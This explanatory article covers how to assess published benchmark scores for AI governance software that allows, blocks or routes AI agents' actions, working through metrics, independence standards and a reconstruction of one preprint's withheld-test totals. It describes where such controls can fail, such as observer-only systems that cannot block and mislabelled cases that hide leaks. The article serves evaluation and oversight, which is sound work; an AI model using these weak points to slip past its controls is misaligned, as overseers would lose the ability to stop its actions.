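# AI Governance Benchmarks: Withheld Test Data, Self-Reported Results and Independent Verification

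## What an AI governance system is, and what counts as verifying a claim about it

An AI governance system is software that decides what another AI system may do. It allows each output or action, blocks it, or sends it to a person for review, and it records its decision. Companies install such software to control AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages and changing files. Developers of governance systems publish test scores to show that their software decides correctly. Often the developer wrote, ran and marked the test and kept the test cases private. How much a buyer can conclude from such a score depends on who has checked it and how, and standards bodies have fairly exact terms for describing such checks.

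### One decision, from request to record

An agent that has finished a sales report might ask to publish the file at a public web address. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses such a request to introduce a governance design, which it tests on a protected benchmark. The request can look like a typed command in one product, a call to a software tool in another and a step in a remotely hosted session in a third, so the governance software first translates it into a common form. The software then looks up facts about the boundary the file would cross: whether the destination is public, who owns it, whether the agent is using a company or personal account, whether the file contains sensitive material and whether anyone could undo the publication.

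The software uses these facts to pick a route. In Wang's list, it can allow, review or block an action, ask for more evidence, defer when it is uncertain, or only record an action that it had no means of stopping. If the route calls for approval, the action waits for a person. The software then stores the outcome and the evidence so that somebody can replay the decision later.

Some governance software can only record an agent's action, because it receives its information after the agent has acted. Wang distinguishes these "observe only" cases from approvals that can pause an action. A test that scores only the decision would give both kinds full marks.

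Other designs work similarly. In one scenario from *Think Before You Act* (2026), a forecasting agent requests access to a shop's sales data. The software retrieves three rules, determines that the request only reads data, allows it, and records that reasoning in a log that accepts new entries but no edits.

A buyer comparing two such products may have little except the published scores to go on. An auditor treats the same scores as claims to check. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists among its audit questions whether a system's controls and performance are "as claimed". *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) points out that regulators issue certifications, and boards approve deployments, because they believe the evidence they are given. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025),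 a brief for policymakers, offers three questions for anyone relying on such evidence: what exactly does the company claim, what did it test, and do the two match? If a developer tests its software on file-sharing requests and then advertises protection against data leaks in general, the claim and the test do not match.

### What the scores measure

Testers produce most published scores in the same two steps, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) sets out formally. First, they compare the system's decisions with reference labels, the answers that the test's author marked as correct, and count how often each combination of decision and label occurs. Then they use a formula to reduce these counts to one number, called an aggregate metric. Ten invented cases are enough to show the common formulas.

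| Case | What the agent asks to do | Correct answer | System's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read last month's sales figures | allow | allow |
| 2 | Summarise an internal memo | allow | allow |
| 3 | Save a draft in the team's folder | allow | allow |
| 4 | Search the public web | allow | allow |
| 5 | Check the spelling of a report | allow | allow |
| 6 | Post an approved press release | allow | review |
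| 7 | Email a draft contract to an outside law firm | review | review |
| 8 | Share a price list with a supplier | review | allow |
| 9 | Publish the customer list at a public address | block | block |
| 10 | Copy source code to a personal account | block | allow |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The other metrics are calculated separately for each possible answer. Precision for "block" is the share of the system's blocks that were correct. The system blocked one request, correctly, so its precision is 100%. Recall for "block" is the share of requests that should have been blocked that the system did block, here one out of two, or 50%. A buyer worried about leaks will look at recall, while one worried about interrupted work will look at precision.

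F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower value: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for all the answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.77 |
| review | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
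| block | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

That gives a macro-F1 of 0.65. A second formula, also called macro-F1, first averages the three precisions (0.74) and the three recalls (0.61), then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages, which gives 0.67 for the same ten decisions. The gap is small here, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that it can reach 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank the same systems differently, so a published macro-F1 is ambiguous unless its formula is also given.

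Accuracy can also mislead, because software that allowed everything would score 60% on these ten cases without ever stopping a leak. Accuracy also depends on how common each answer is in the test set, as Opitz points out. If the test included six more routine requests and the system again got five right and one wrong, its accuracy would rise to 75% although the software had not changed. Recall averaged over the three answers does not have this weakness, and is 0.61 in both versions of the test.

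Every one of these formulas takes the "correct answer" column as given. None of them can show that the column is right.

### Who does the checking

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 from two international standards bodies, classifies assessments by the interest of whoever carries them out. A first-party assessment comes from the person or organisation that provides the product, such as a designer, owner, investor or advertiser. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control also performs a first-party assessment. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or potential customer. Consumer groups and some regulators are also second parties because they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

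A self-reported result is one that a developer measures and publishes about its own system. Under these definitions, it is first-party evidence, even if the developer hires a consultancy to run the test under the developer's direction.

ISO/IEC define independence narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. They treat impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as a separate term. A testing firm can be independent without being impartial, because a firm that no developer controls may still hope for the developer's next contract.

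The same standard distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim is true, and ISO/IEC apply it to events that have already happened or results already obtained, such as "our software scored 70% on this test". Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, such as "our software will keep your customer list private". Software engineers define the terms differently. In NASA's *IV&amp;V Services Overview* (independent verification and validation), verification checks whether a team is building the product right, and validation checks whether it is building the right product. It is therefore worth asking vendors which sense they mean when they call a result "verified".

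First-party evidence has advantages. NTIA noted in 2024 that developers have the best access to the relevant material and that internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones. Two trade associations, one for software companies and one for insurers, told the agency that publicly disclosing internal assessments could make them less thorough. But people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) told the agency that letting developers certify their own software was a clear conflict of interest. NTIA concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. The concern that disclosure makes assessments less thorough seems sound for internal drafts, but it is much weaker once a developer has chosen to advertise the score.

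### How an exact rerun can reproduce a wrong answer

The obvious way to check a score is to run the test again. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research, defines three terms for this in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means an independent group can get the same result using the authors' artifacts, such as software and data. Replicability means an independent group can get the same result using artifacts it developed completely on its own.

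Older papers may use the last two words the other way round, because ACM later swapped its definitions to match the usage of other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Badges that ACM awarded up to May 14, 2020 carry the old meanings. ETAPS, a group of software conferences, bases its own badges on the 2020 version.

Now suppose that whoever labelled case 10 in the table above typed "allow" by mistake. The system did allow the agent to copy source code to a personal account, so the scoring script counts the decision as correct, and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Recall for "block" rises even more, from 50% to 100%, because case 9 is now the only case with that label and the system got it right. Macro-F1 rises from 0.65 to 0.79.

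The developer runs the test again and gets 100%. An outside group runs the developer's files on its own computers and also gets 100%, so in ACM's terms it has reproduced the result. Both scores are calculated correctly, but the software still lets the source code out. More reruns will not reveal the error, because each one compares the same decision with the same wrong label. In the first version of its policy, ACM itself described a rerun with author-supplied artifacts as a weak check, though an important first step.

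A person who read the ten cases would probably spot the mistake within a minute. Outsiders cannot make this check on a protected corpus, a set of test cases that is withheld from them in whole or in part.

### Three kinds of independence

A checker who gets access may still depend on the developer in other ways. Engineers of safety-critical software have thought about this problem for decades. The current edition of IEEE standard 1012 (IEEE, 2025) covers the processes for determining whether a product meets its requirements and suits its intended use. NASA summarises the three kinds of independence that IEEE defines.

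Technical independence means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the product, separately from the developer. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check and chooses what to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developer's controls the budget. NASA funds its own checking programme from a central directorate, although individual projects may also buy the programme's services directly.

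A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software called independence the most misunderstood characteristic of independent verification and validation, and described it as freedom to operate without interference or restraint. According to NASA, most projects still consider ordinary verification and validation sufficient and do not recognise what independence adds.

These tests are stricter than ISO/IEC's. A laboratory hired by a governance vendor can count as a third party under ISO/IEC 17000 if the vendor does not control it. In IEEE's sense, however, the laboratory lacks financial independence if the vendor pays it, and it also lacks managerial independence if the vendor decides which features it may test. NASA's summary leaves out the freedom to publish a bad result, which matters a great deal to a buyer.

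### Five levels of checking

Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logged every disagreement by its doctors and kept records that an outsider could audit. The second has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can defend a decision to keep using the model.

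The same reasoning applies to a governance system's score. Combining the distinctions that ISO/IEC, ACM and IEEE draw gives a five-level scale, which none of them uses in this form.

| Level | What happens | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare assertion | The developer publishes a number. | Totals that do not add up | An invented or mistyped number, and every error in the rows below |
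| 2. Internal reproducibility | The developer reruns its own test and gets the same number. | Typing errors, lost files, a single lucky run | Misreporting, wrong labels, cases that are too easy |
| 3. Outside re-run | Another party repeats the test with the developer's materials. | Invented numbers, settings that the developer left out | Wrong labels, easy cases, software tuned to the test |
| 4. Outside test on the outsider's own cases | Another party writes and labels new cases and runs the developer's system on them. | The developer's wrong labels, gaps in coverage, tuning to known cases | The outsider's own mistakes, and a developer that steers the test or suppresses the result |
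| 5. Independent verification | A party without a stake in the result checks the claim, controls the test and is free to publish. | Steering and suppression | Honest mistakes, situations that nobody thought of, later changes to the software |

A reader can rarely tell the first two levels apart, because a developer that has rerun its test fifty times publishes the same kind of statement as one that has run it once. Srivastava and Sah argue that evidence is not verifiable if only the developer attests to it. They ask for logged inputs, a documented method and access for an independent party, which are roughly the conditions for reaching level 3.

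Level 3 corresponds to ACM's reproducibility. Level 4 resembles replicability but requires less, since the outsider builds a new test but runs it on the developer's software unchanged. Level 4 improves on level 3 by using new cases with new labels, so the mistake in case 10 does not carry over. New cases also reduce the risk of contamination, which means that test cases or their answers reached the system or its developers before the test.

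Level 4 does not make level 3 redundant. An outsider who writes new cases and measures 55% learns something about the software, but does not show that the developer's 70% was false, because the two numbers come from different tests. Only a rerun of the original test checks the 70% directly. A verifier at level 5 who wants to settle a published claim will usually need both a rerun, to check whether the reported number is accurate, and new cases, to check whether the software performs similarly outside the original test.

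ISO/IEC's party labels do not correspond exactly to the levels, because the labels describe the assessor's interest and the levels describe the work done. A buyer who tests a product on requests from its own offices performs a second-party assessment at level 4. That assessment may be more useful to the buyer than a third party's rerun of the vendor's cases.

Even level 5 evidence goes out of date. Srivastava and Sah list "temporal validity" among the properties of usable evidence. If a developer retrains a system after it was tested, the test is no longer current evidence about that system.

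### Where third-party assessments of AI models fit

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the companies that build the largest AI models. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among member firms and distinguishes three functions that an outside assessor can serve. The report covers dangerous model capabilities and the safeguards against them, but the functions also apply fairly easily to governance software.

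Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. In one form, replication testing, the assessor reruns key evaluations, sometimes with identical prompts and scoring methods. This is level 3, and ACM would now call it reproduction. Frontier Model Forum staff and members acknowledge that the assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the scoring rules, that both are often hard to get, and that the models' outputs vary from run to run. Reruns often reveal small problems, such as an implementation error or a surprising sensitivity to prompt wording.

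Two other forms of confirmation involve reading. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. In a holistic review, the assessor asks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. Neither has its own level, but both belong beside level 3 because the assessor works with the developer's materials. A reviewer who sees the test cases could find the wrong label in case 10, which reruns would miss no matter how often they were repeated. However, the Forum notes that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

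Robustness means testing the same safety claim with different methods, which the assessor chooses. These include adversarial testing, where the assessor tries to get around the safeguards as an attacker would. This is level 4. Level 5 also requires that the assessor has no stake, controls the test and may publish, and the Forum's conditions do not require all three. The Forum says every effective assessment needs rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and secure handling of information, but it does not list a right to publish. It also accepts open-ended assessments by a developer's own staff if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. Under ISO/IEC 17000, those would be first-party assessments.

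Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or extra staff, for example a biosecurity specialist who helps design an internal test. The Forum describes this as less about evaluating claims than about extending the developer's capacity. It can make a first-party test much better, but the result remains at level 1 or 2 until someone outside checks it, even if the developer's announcement mentions third-party experts.

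## Reading published totals when the test cases are withheld

A reader who cannot see a developer's test cases can still check the published totals against one another. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (PCAA), a preprint dated May 31, 2026, withholds its test cases but includes enough numbers to try this. Its sole author, Wang, lists a company, Ond Holdings, as an affiliation, so the results are first-party evidence.

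PCAA, the design from the earlier file-publishing example, has the software look up facts about an action before choosing a route for it. PCAA attaches a certificate to each proposed action, recording what the action is, which boundary it crosses, who approved it and how it ended.

### The test

Wang began with 24 seed cases, original test cases from which a tester generates variants. The test replays each seed in four families of runtime, the software environment in which an agent works:

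- a developer toolkit, where the governance code sits inside the agent program
- a gateway that the agent's requests pass through
- a hosted platform that runs the agent and owns its sessions
- an observer, which receives records after the agent has acted and has little or no power to stop it.

Replaying each of the 24 seeds four times gives 96 runs, or "traces". The correct answer for each trace is one of four the software can give: allow, require approval, block, or "simulate first", which means trying the action out before it has any real effect.

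| Correct answer | Traces | Seeds (traces ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 24 | 6 |
| Simulate first | 20 | 5 |
| Require approval | 28 | 7 |
| Block | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 96 | 24 |

Wang publishes these counts, the total scores, the results of three reruns with one component removed, and the names of six kinds of situation that the seeds cover, such as internal reads, external data transfers and destructive actions. Wang withholds the scenarios, the exact policy thresholds, the weights in one baseline and the rules for particular connectors. The stated reason is that a full release could turn the benchmark into "an implementation playbook".

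The published scores compare PCAA with two simpler methods: a set of static rules, and a scalar heuristic that reduces an action to a single number and compares it with thresholds.

| Score | PCAA | Static rules | Scalar heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| Macro-F1 | 1.000 | 0.493 | 0.296 |
| Severe recall | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| Block precision | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.182 |

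PCAA also has perfect scores for the stability and replayability of its records, but it scores only 0.516 for receipt completeness, the average share of expected records that arrived from the runtime. Wang attributes the low figure to the mix of runtimes, some of which supply few records. This mix also affects how to interpret the perfect accuracy. The observer family contributes 24 of the 96 traces, and the correct answer for six of those is "block". The software is scored as correct on all six, even though an observer may be unable to block anything.

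Wang is fairly careful about what the scores support. He says that a perfect score on a protected benchmark does not mean runtime governance is solved, and that the software's routes "align closely" with the categories the benchmark was designed to test. He calls the totals reproducible "inside the maintained reference implementation", a claim of internal reproducibility, which is level 2 on the five-level scale. He disclaims "universal third-party verification" and asks readers to treat some of the paper's empirical claims as historical baselines rather than descriptions of the current system. He also says that PCAA is less useful where a deployment cannot supply meaningful records or enforce approvals before an action takes effect.

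### Are the totals possible?

None of the calculations about PCAA from here on appear in Wang's paper. They use only its published totals.

The label counts add up to the expected 96. PCAA sent 29.2% of traces to review and 20.8% to simulation, and blocked 25.0%, which match 28, 20 and 24 out of 96. These rates add no new information, because software that makes no mistakes must give each answer as often as it appears among the labels.

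Another check, from psychology, is the GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised to find averages that are impossible for the stated number of participants. If 24 people each answer a question with a whole number, the average multiplied by 24 is the sum of their answers, so it must be a whole number, apart from rounding. The test also works for accuracy, which is an average where each case counts as 1 or 0. With 96 traces, 56 correct decisions give 0.583 and 57 give 0.594, so a developer that reported 0.590 would have made a mistake in either the score or the number of cases.

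All the accuracies in the table pass the test. With 96 traces, only 97 of the 1,001 three-decimal values from 0.000 to 1.000 are possible, so a number chosen at random would fail about nine times out of ten. But the test is useless for checking the headline result of 1.000, because that score is possible with any number of cases.

### Ninety-six traces, or 24 cases?

Static rules were right in 56 traces and the scalar heuristic in 36. Both counts are divisible by four, so they are equivalent to 14 and 9 of the 24 seeds. The two accuracies below 1.000 among the reruns with a component removed are also multiples of 1/24. If the counts could fall anywhere, each would be divisible by four about a quarter of the time, and the chance that all four would be is roughly 1 in 256.

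The most likely explanation is that each seed got the same result in all four runtime families, but the totals do not prove it. Eight wrong traces, for instance, could come from two seeds that failed in every family or from eight seeds that failed only in the observer family. Wang could settle this by publishing accuracy for each family, without revealing anything about the scenarios.

If the explanation is right, the replays are a sensible way to test one of the paper's main claims, that the software treats the same action consistently in different environments, but the second, third and fourth replays of an action add very little evidence about how often the software will misjudge a new one. For a buyer who wants to know that rate, the test contains about 24 cases.

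Statisticians call such groups of related cases clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for them when scoring language models. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which for a score s on n independent right-or-wrong questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This formula assumes that every question adds fresh information. Miller's correction goes through each pair of questions within a cluster and multiplies their distances from the average score. If questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows:

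clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (sum of the products) ÷ n²

If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and nothing changes. If they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

Real benchmarks usually fall between these extremes. MGSM, one of Miller's examples, has 250 school mathematics questions translated into several languages to make 2,500. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. For MGSM it is about 700, well above 250, because a model that solves a problem in one language may fail it in another. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,030.

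If the 96 traces in PCAA's test formed clusters of four that always agreed, the ratio would be 2 and the effective sample size would be 24. The static rules' score would then be 58%, give or take 20 percentage points, compared with 10 points if the traces were unrelated.

Repeated runs are useful when software gives different answers to the same question. Miller splits the uncertainty of a score into two parts, the choice of questions and randomness in the answers. Running each question several times reduces only the second part. PCAA took 0.35 milliseconds per decision on average, which is far too fast for a large language model and suggests ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same question. If so, the replays did not reduce the uncertainty of its score, because its answers had no randomness.

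Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Wang publishes both, 24 clusters and 96 questions, so readers can make this correction.

### What a score without errors can support

The standard error formula fails for PCAA's own score. With s = 1, s(1 − s) is zero, so the error bar has zero width whether the test has 24 cases or three. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider this family of formulas suitable for benchmarks with thousands of examples but inadequate for small, specialised ones. Their title puts the boundary at a few hundred, far above 24. Many readers never see the problem because, as Bowyer and colleagues also point out, people who report benchmark results rarely quantify statistical uncertainty.

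A direct calculation works better here. Suppose the software would misjudge a share p of all the requests it might receive. The chance that n unrelated requests contain no error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean result would be a remarkable coincidence. The conventional limit is the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate.

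| Cases without an error | n | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All traces, if unrelated | 96 | 3.1% |
| All seeds | 24 | 11.7% |
| "Require approval" seeds | 7 | 34.8% |
| "Block" seeds | 6 | 39.3% |
| "Simulate first" seeds | 5 | 45.1% |

With 24 seeds, software that gets roughly one request in nine wrong could still get a perfect score. A buyer worried about leaks should look at the "block" row. Blocking six actions out of six is a recall of 100%, but software that misses more than a third of such actions could get the same result by luck. To lower the upper bound on the error rate to 1%, a tester would need 299 unrelated cases with no errors.

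Even these bounds are generous in assuming that somebody drew the cases at random from the requests the software will face. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, describes this as drawing from an unseen "question universe". Wang's seeds are templates that the paper describes as spanning four outcomes, with nearly equal numbers for each. The mix would be quite different at a company whose agents mostly read files. An author who selects cases by hand may also choose unusually difficult ones, in which case the real error rate could be lower than the test implies. The 11.7% figure is therefore the bound that a clean result on 24 cases could have established under ideal sampling, not an estimate of PCAA's error rate.

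### Consistency tests for several scores at once

Developers usually publish more than one score, and scores calculated from the same decisions constrain each other. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents a general method, based on this constraint, for checking whether any single set of decisions could have produced all the published scores.

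If a test has two answers, "positive" and "negative", and the reader knows how many cases of each it contains, the only unknowns are how many positives and how many negatives the system got right. A computer can try every combination of these two counts, calculate the scores and compare them with the published ones, allowing for rounding. For larger tests, Fazekas and Kovács save time by trying only the values of the first count and solving the score formulas for the range in which the second must lie. If the published scores are averages over several test sets, they use integer programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy many conditions.

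*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) presents free software that checks whether reported scores could all come from the same test results. It covers 20 common scores and also handles tests with more than two possible answers. In the paper's example, a system correctly classifies 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative cases, which gives an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. Changing only the accuracy to 0.8474 leaves no combination of correct counts that fits all three scores, so the software reports an inconsistency.

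If no combination fits the scores, then either the scores or the reader's assumptions about the test are certainly wrong. Unlike the result of a statistical test, this conclusion doesn't depend on chance. If a combination does fit, the scores are possible but could still be wrong.

In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) applied such checks to 49 papers on predicting software faults. According to Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, 22 contained demonstrable errors. An inconsistency need not mean dishonesty. Destefanis and colleagues report that, in the pioneering work on this method, the researchers concerned confirmed that a typing error had caused the problem in their papers.

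Readers can sometimes work out from published scores how the researchers built the test. Fazekas and Kovács did this for programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The retina appears as a disc, and the area outside it, about 30% of the pixels, contains no vessels. Some researchers counted these easy pixels as correct answers and others left them out, usually without saying which. Fazekas and Kovács checked the scores in 100 papers against both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither, but each of the others fitted exactly one, which showed whether the easy pixels had been included. They found that the papers' rankings of programs relied on scores that were not comparable.

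A second example, closer to the replay problem, involves several groups that reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The public dataset they used contained 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. One group reported an accuracy of 0.9447 from a procedure that splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, but did not say how the positive cases were distributed among the parts. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 possible distributions, and none could produce the published scores. The scores became possible with 244 positives, the number the group had mentioned reaching by adding synthetic recordings. Most likely the group created near-copies of its positive cases before splitting the data, so copies of the same recording ended up in both the training and the test parts. Other researchers had already reached this conclusion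 about 11 papers, but they had to rebuild the methods first.

In both examples the dataset was public, so the checkers knew the number of positive and negative cases without relying on the authors. When the corpus is protected, the developer that reports the scores also reports the number of cases.

### Rebuilding the static-rules baseline

The same method can show how Wang's static rules performed, which matters because Wang considers PCAA's lead over the baselines more important than its perfect score. Static rules were wrong on 10 of the 24 seeds, and PCAA was right on all ten. If the two methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of PCAA being right on all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The sample is small but large enough to show a difference this big on cases of this kind. This leaves open what kind of baseline the static rules were.

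This calculation assumes that each seed got the same result in all four families, that macro-F1 is the plain average of the four F1 values, and that the static rules blocked all six "block" seeds. Their block precision was 0.400, so they made 15 blocks, six of them correct. That leaves nine other decisions. The rules were right on 14 seeds altogether, so eight of these nine were correct. A search through all the ways to divide eight correct decisions and one error among the remaining answers finds one that gives a macro-F1 of 0.493.

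| Answer | Seeds with this label | Times the rules gave it | Times correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Simulate first | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Require approval | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Block | 6 | 15 | 6 | 0.57 |

The static rules handled all the "allow" and "block" seeds correctly, so the one mistaken request for approval must have been on a "simulate first" seed. The rules blocked the other four "simulate first" seeds and five of the "require approval" seeds. In this reconstruction, they were too strict but never let through anything they should have stopped, so PCAA's advantage is that it interrupts less work. A buyer who mainly fears leaks would have been equally safe with either system on these 24 seeds.

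If we drop the assumption that the rules caught every "block" seed, other arrangements also fit the accuracy, macro-F1 and block precision. Here are two of them, beside the one above.

| Answer | All six "block" seeds caught | Four caught | Two caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 6 correct of 6 given | 6 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Simulate first | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Require approval | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
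| Block | 6 of 15 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

These describe very different products. In the last column, the rules mostly require approval and block only two of the six actions they should block.

The rules' "severe recall" of 1.000 does not settle the question, because it does not establish that they caught every "block" seed. Wang never defines the term, and it cannot mean recall on the "block" seeds, because the scalar heuristic scored 0.778. With six such seeds, recall can be 0.667 or 0.833 but nothing in between. The heuristic's block precision of 0.182 is further evidence, because with 24 seeds and nine correct decisions it can only mean two correct blocks out of 11. The heuristic therefore caught two of the six "block" seeds, or 33%, while its severe recall was 78%.

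With 24 or fewer seeds, the only fractions that round to 0.778 are 7/9 and 14/18. Eighteen seeds have a label other than "allow", so severe recall may be the share of those seeds that a method did not allow. Under that definition, at least one set of answers from the heuristic fits all four of its scores: 10 "allow" answers with 6 correct, 3 "require approval" answers with 1 correct, 11 "block" answers with 2 correct, and no "simulate first" answers. But Wang may equally have marked nine particular seeds as severe, and readers cannot tell from the totals which definition Wang used.

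If severe recall has the 18-seed meaning, the static rules allowed nothing that they should have stopped, which excludes the arrangement with four "block" seeds caught. Wang also writes that the baselines "depend more heavily on hard blocks" than PCAA, which blocked six seeds, so any arrangement in which the rules blocked only five is excluded too. A search of the remaining arrangements leaves only the one with 15 blocks. The most plausible reconstruction is therefore that the rules are merely too strict, but this depends on a guess about what severe recall means, since the metric is undefined.

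Undefined or unusual metrics have caused problems elsewhere. Fazekas and Kovács found that the scores in a highly cited paper on skin lesions could not be produced by the normal definitions, only by an unusual weighting that made recall equal to accuracy.

The comparison may also be unfair, because the static rules may not have been able to answer "simulate first". In the most plausible reconstruction they never did, and Wang's comparison does not list the answers available to each baseline. A method that can only allow, ask or block will fail all five "simulate first" seeds however good its rules are, so its accuracy cannot exceed 19/24 (0.792) and its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.684. On the other 19 seeds, the static rules would have scored 14 (74%) against 19 for PCAA. That would leave five disagreements instead of ten, and the chance of PCAA winning all five by luck is 1 in 32. PCAA still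 looks better, but by a smaller margin than 1.000 against 0.583 suggests. The extra answer could be a real advantage of the product, but the test would then show that a fourth answer is useful without showing that PCAA judges actions more accurately.

This guesswork would be unnecessary if the paper included a four-by-four table for each method, showing how often the method made each decision for each correct answer. The table's 16 counts would not describe any of the scenarios.

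### Errors that arithmetic cannot find

PCAA's published totals pass every check described here. This is weak evidence that they are correct, because the totals would still add up if they contained the most important kinds of error.

Someone who invents a test result can still produce a consistent table by making up whole numbers of correct and incorrect decisions and calculating the scores from them. Consistency tests detect mistyped digits, wrongly described test sets and scores that were made up directly. Wang's paper shows no sign of these problems.

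As in the earlier ten-case example, readers cannot detect wrong labels here. Wrong labels could also distort the comparison, because a baseline that judged a mislabelled seed correctly would lose marks for it. The risk is greater if the same people write the labels and the software, since a mistaken view of what the policy should be will affect both.

Easy cases can also inflate a published total, but the baselines give some evidence of difficulty. Static rules failed on 10 of the 24 seeds, so the test was not trivial for a method of that type. However, if five of those failures happened because the rules lacked an answer, those five are not evidence that the seeds were difficult. In the retinal example, a large share of easy pixels raised the scores in some papers, and checkers could detect this only because the images were public.

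The hardest error to detect is a test that fits the system because the developer built them together. A team can run 24 cases, look at the failures, adjust the software and repeat until everything passes. This is a normal and useful way to develop software, but the final score then reflects how thoroughly the team fixed known problems. To measure performance on unknown ones, developers keep some cases aside until the software is finished, and Wang does not report doing so. The names of several published situation types also sound close to an answer, such as "simulation-guarded mutation" (a change that the software should simulate first) and "destructive denied path". If the seeds resemble their type names, the test may mainly check whether the software applies its own categories consistently.

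### A released test for a withheld product

A month later, the same author made nearly the opposite choice in *CAVA* (Wang, 2026), which describes a lower layer of the same product that recognises when differently written commands amount to the same action. The paper says that it comes with the test harness, including 96 seeds, 384 variants, the scoring code and the command that runs it, but gives no address for the repository. The production version of the command interpreter, the customer rules and the policy thresholds stay private. Outsiders who obtain the files can therefore read the cases and dispute the labels, which is impossible for PCAA. They can also rerun the test on the open version of the software, but they cannot find out whether the product a customer buys performs as well. The large totals again need some care, because CAVA scores 1.000 on all nine of its measures but, by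 the paper's own list, each measure has only 6 to 16 scored checks, some of which belong to reruns with components removed. Wang acknowledges that withholding the production components limits full reproduction, that developers can overfit a fixed public test, and that CAVA will become more credible once other people also write cases.

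## What an ablation shows when outsiders cannot run it

Wang gives PCAA's perfect score less weight as evidence than the results he got when he removed parts of the software and ran the same protected benchmark again. These reruns, called ablations, are meant to show what the removed parts do. Outsiders cannot repeat Wang's ablations without the withheld cases, so they have to judge them from a table of 16 numbers.

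### The logic of removing one part

In an ablation, the tester runs the full system, removes one part, runs the same test again and attributes the difference to that part. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the tester credits the part with ten percentage points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, counts a clean ablation among the strongest signs that an evaluation is credible.

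This inference depends on three conditions. First, nothing else can change between the two runs. For example, removing a part that looks up web addresses might also make the software faster, and if the test counts slow decisions as errors, the score will mix the two effects. Second, the tester must not retune the remaining parts, because that could also change the score. The drop in score then shows how much the existing product relies on the part, but it may overstate how much worse a product designed without the part would be, because its developer would probably have adjusted the other rules to compensate. Third, the effect of removing one part must not depend on which other parts are present.

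The last condition fails easily. Suppose a governance system has one part that checks where a file is going and another that scans it for customer names. A tester gives the system 20 requests that would leak data.

| Parts switched on | Leaks blocked, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Both | 18 |
| Destination check only | 18 |
| Content scan only | 18 |
| Neither | 4 |

Removing either part alone does not reduce the number of blocked leaks, so a table of single removals would show no contribution from either. A developer who relied on that table and removed both would lose 14 of the 18 blocks. If the system instead stopped those 14 leaks only when both parts flagged them, removing either part would lose all 14, and the two losses would add up to 28.

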